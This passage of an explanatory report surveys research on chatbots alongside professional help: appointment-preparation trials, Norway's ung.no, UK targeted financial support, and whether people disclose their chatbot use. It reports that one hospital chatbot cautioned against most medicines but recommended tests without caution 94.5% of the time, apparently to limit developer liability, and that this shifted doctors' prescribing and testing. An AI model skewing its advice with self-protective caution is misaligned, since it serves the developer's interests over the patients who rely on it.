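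Young people in another project helped design a more ambitious chatbot called Mia, described in *Young people’s perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*. Mia would remember a person's history, so they wouldn't have to repeat it to each new professional, and would prepare them for sessions. This too is only a design, so it doesn't show that more people would get care.

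### Preparing for an appointment

The evidence is better for chatbots that prepare people for an appointment they already have. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use a chatbot before seeing a specialist, use it with help from staff, or not use it. The chatbot asked about their symptoms for about three and a half minutes, then sent the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests.

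Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for patients who didn't use it. Despite the shorter visits, chatbot users found it easier to communicate with the doctor (3.99 compared with 3.44 on a five-point scale) and rated the doctor more attentive.

Shorter consultations could make doctors easier to see. Doctors in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors outside it. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to take part, and the two groups' patients spent about the same time in the waiting room.

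The hospital experiment in *Directional AI Advice*, which covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits, had less favourable results. Its chatbot advised patients instead of giving doctors a report. Offering the chatbot didn't change how many patients attended. Patients with access were less satisfied and less willing to follow the doctor's advice, but they were about as likely as other patients to buy their medicines and complete their tests. Doctors found that these patients described their symptoms more clearly.

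Access to the chatbot also reduced the share of doctor visits with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients used the chatbot, so the effects on users were probably about six times as large.

These changes matched the chatbot's advice. It attached cautions to most mentions of medicines but recommended tests without any caution 94.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to developers trying to avoid legal liability, since recommending the wrong drug is riskier for a company than recommending an unnecessary test. Fewer antibiotics may help patients who didn't need them but harm those who did, and the researchers don't say whether patients were better off overall.

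A patient can therefore see a doctor and still be influenced by a chatbot's mistakes. Patients may have liked the first chatbot more because it gave the doctor information, while the second gave patients advice that could conflict with the doctor's. Everyone in both trials already had a doctor to see, so neither trial shows whether preparing with a chatbot leads more people to see a professional.

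### A trusted service that takes two days

The wait for a reply can be a barrier even when a professional service is free and anonymous. At Norway's ung.no, professionals answer questions that young people send in. The service answered about 104,000 questions in a year and took about two days on average to reply, according to Science Norway's *Young people prefer AI when they have questions about mental health*. ChatGPT replies to the same questions in seconds.

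In an experiment by Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad, young Norwegians who knew who had written each answer preferred the professionals' answers. But someone who is upset at midnight has to choose between a chatbot's answer now and a more trusted answer from a professional two days later.

ChatGPT has advantages besides speed. In an earlier study, 123 students compared answers from ChatGPT and professionals without knowing which was which. About half preferred ChatGPT's, a fifth preferred the professionals', and the rest liked both equally. The students found ChatGPT's answers clear, practical and empathetic. A faster ung.no might still lose some users to ChatGPT.

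The service recently cut its average reply time to about one day, and it aims to answer urgent questions within a few hours. It also directs people to earlier answers they can read while they wait. Science Norway doesn't report whether the faster replies have led fewer young people to ask ChatGPT instead. Skjuve suggests professionals could use AI to improve the language and structure of their answers while remaining responsible for the content. That could save time only if checking a draft is faster than writing one.

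### Cheaper financial advice

In the UK, fewer than one in ten people get regulated financial advice, and nearly one in five turn to family, friends or social media for help with decisions, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA sets out timeline for targeted support introduction*. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, has tried to fill the gap with "targeted support", which began on 6 April 2026.

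Under these rules, according to the FCA, authorised banks, pension providers and other firms can make suggestions for groups of customers with common characteristics. For example, a firm might suggest that customers in their fifties who have saved little pay more into their pensions. The firm doesn't have to assess each customer's circumstances in depth, which should make the service much cheaper than full advice. But the suggestion has to be suitable, and the firm should make it only if it would leave customers better off.

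In the earlier example of choosing an adviser, when wrong advice cost £100, the free chatbot was worth £250 and the professional was worth £175 after the £200 fee. If targeted support were free and right 85% of the time, it would be worth £325.

The 85% is invented, and the real figure would depend on how well customers fit their group. Suzy, the 63-year-old who asked a chatbot when to claim her pension, could get a suggestion that suits most people her age but ignores her husband's poor health, a mistake the chatbot may also have made.

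There don't yet seem to be any published results on whether targeted support leaves people better off or makes them rely less on chatbots. Baxter (2025), in *FCA's targeted support rules set to take effect from April 2026*, reports a forecast that at least 18 million people will use it within a decade. Panayi (2026), in *'Slow start' expected for targeted support as rules go live*, reported that commentators expected a slow start and that only 19 firms were using the FCA's pre-application support service in January.

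### How professionals react to clients who use AI

People who consult a chatbot may get a worse reception from professionals. *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) describes four experiments by Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira, each with about 180 to 300 people. Participants read about a client who had received their advice and then consulted either an AI or another human adviser. They were less motivated to work with the client who had consulted an AI, and rated that client as less competent and less warm.

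In one scenario, a travel agent spent an hour helping a client who then booked the trip elsewhere. Participants were less willing to spend time on the client's next trip if the client had booked with an AI agent rather than a human one, according to Monash University's *Revealed*. The lost sale can't explain the difference, because the travel agent lost the booking either way. The researchers think advisers consider AI far inferior to themselves and feel insulted by the comparison. The reaction persisted even when the client had used AI only for background information.

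However, only the first experiment used people with real experience of advising, and all four used imaginary clients. An adviser who feels insulted might still do a good job for a paying client.

Doctors seem to react better, though the evidence is weak. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026) asked 524 US adults how their doctor had reacted when they discussed AI information about symptoms. Of these, 58.2% described a collaborative reaction, 5.7% a dismissive one and 2.7% a defensive one. But all 524 answered, and it is unlikely that they had all had such a conversation, so some were probably guessing.

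Doctors are divided on whether AI tools help their relationship with patients. Of 393 physicians in *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, 40.5% agreed that the tools have a positive influence on it, and 29.2% disagreed.

### Whether people tell anyone

Spassova advises clients not to tell their advisers that they have consulted AI, at least for now. Many people already keep their AI use to themselves. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. About a fifth had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician.

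Young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to have used a chatbot for it (27.7%, compared with 19.2% of everyone surveyed). This doesn't fit the idea that chatbots simply replace professionals, although people with more serious problems may be more likely to seek both kinds of help. Chatbot users who had talked to a physician were not clearly more or less likely to have told anyone about using the chatbot, but the survey included fewer than 200 chatbot users, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

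Fear of a bad reaction may be one reason people don't tell physicians that they have used AI. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) surveyed Polish adults, recruited mainly through Instagram. Of 519 who said they had used AI before a medical visit, 82.5% said they had not told a physician. Among the 235 of these who had never skipped a visit because of AI, 86.4% said they feared a negative reaction, and 74.9% said they didn't want to undermine the physician's authority. The survey didn't confirm that the visits took place, so some people may never have had the chance to tell anyone.

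These fears don't necessarily conflict with the good reactions Kirchberger's participants described. People who expect their doctor to be annoyed may say nothing, so the people who report how the conversation went would mostly be those with approachable doctors.

Keeping quiet about a chatbot's advice makes it harder for a professional to correct its mistakes. If the person with the rash sees a doctor but doesn't mention the steroid cream, the doctor may find ringworm harder to recognise because the cream has calmed the redness. If the person mentions the cream but not the chatbot, the doctor still won't know where the idea of dermatitis came from or what else the chatbot told the person to do.

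McBain and colleagues suggest that clinicians and parents ask young people about their chatbot use instead of waiting for them to bring it up. Asking would take very little effort, but their survey didn't test whether young people would answer honestly or whether honest answers would lead to better care.
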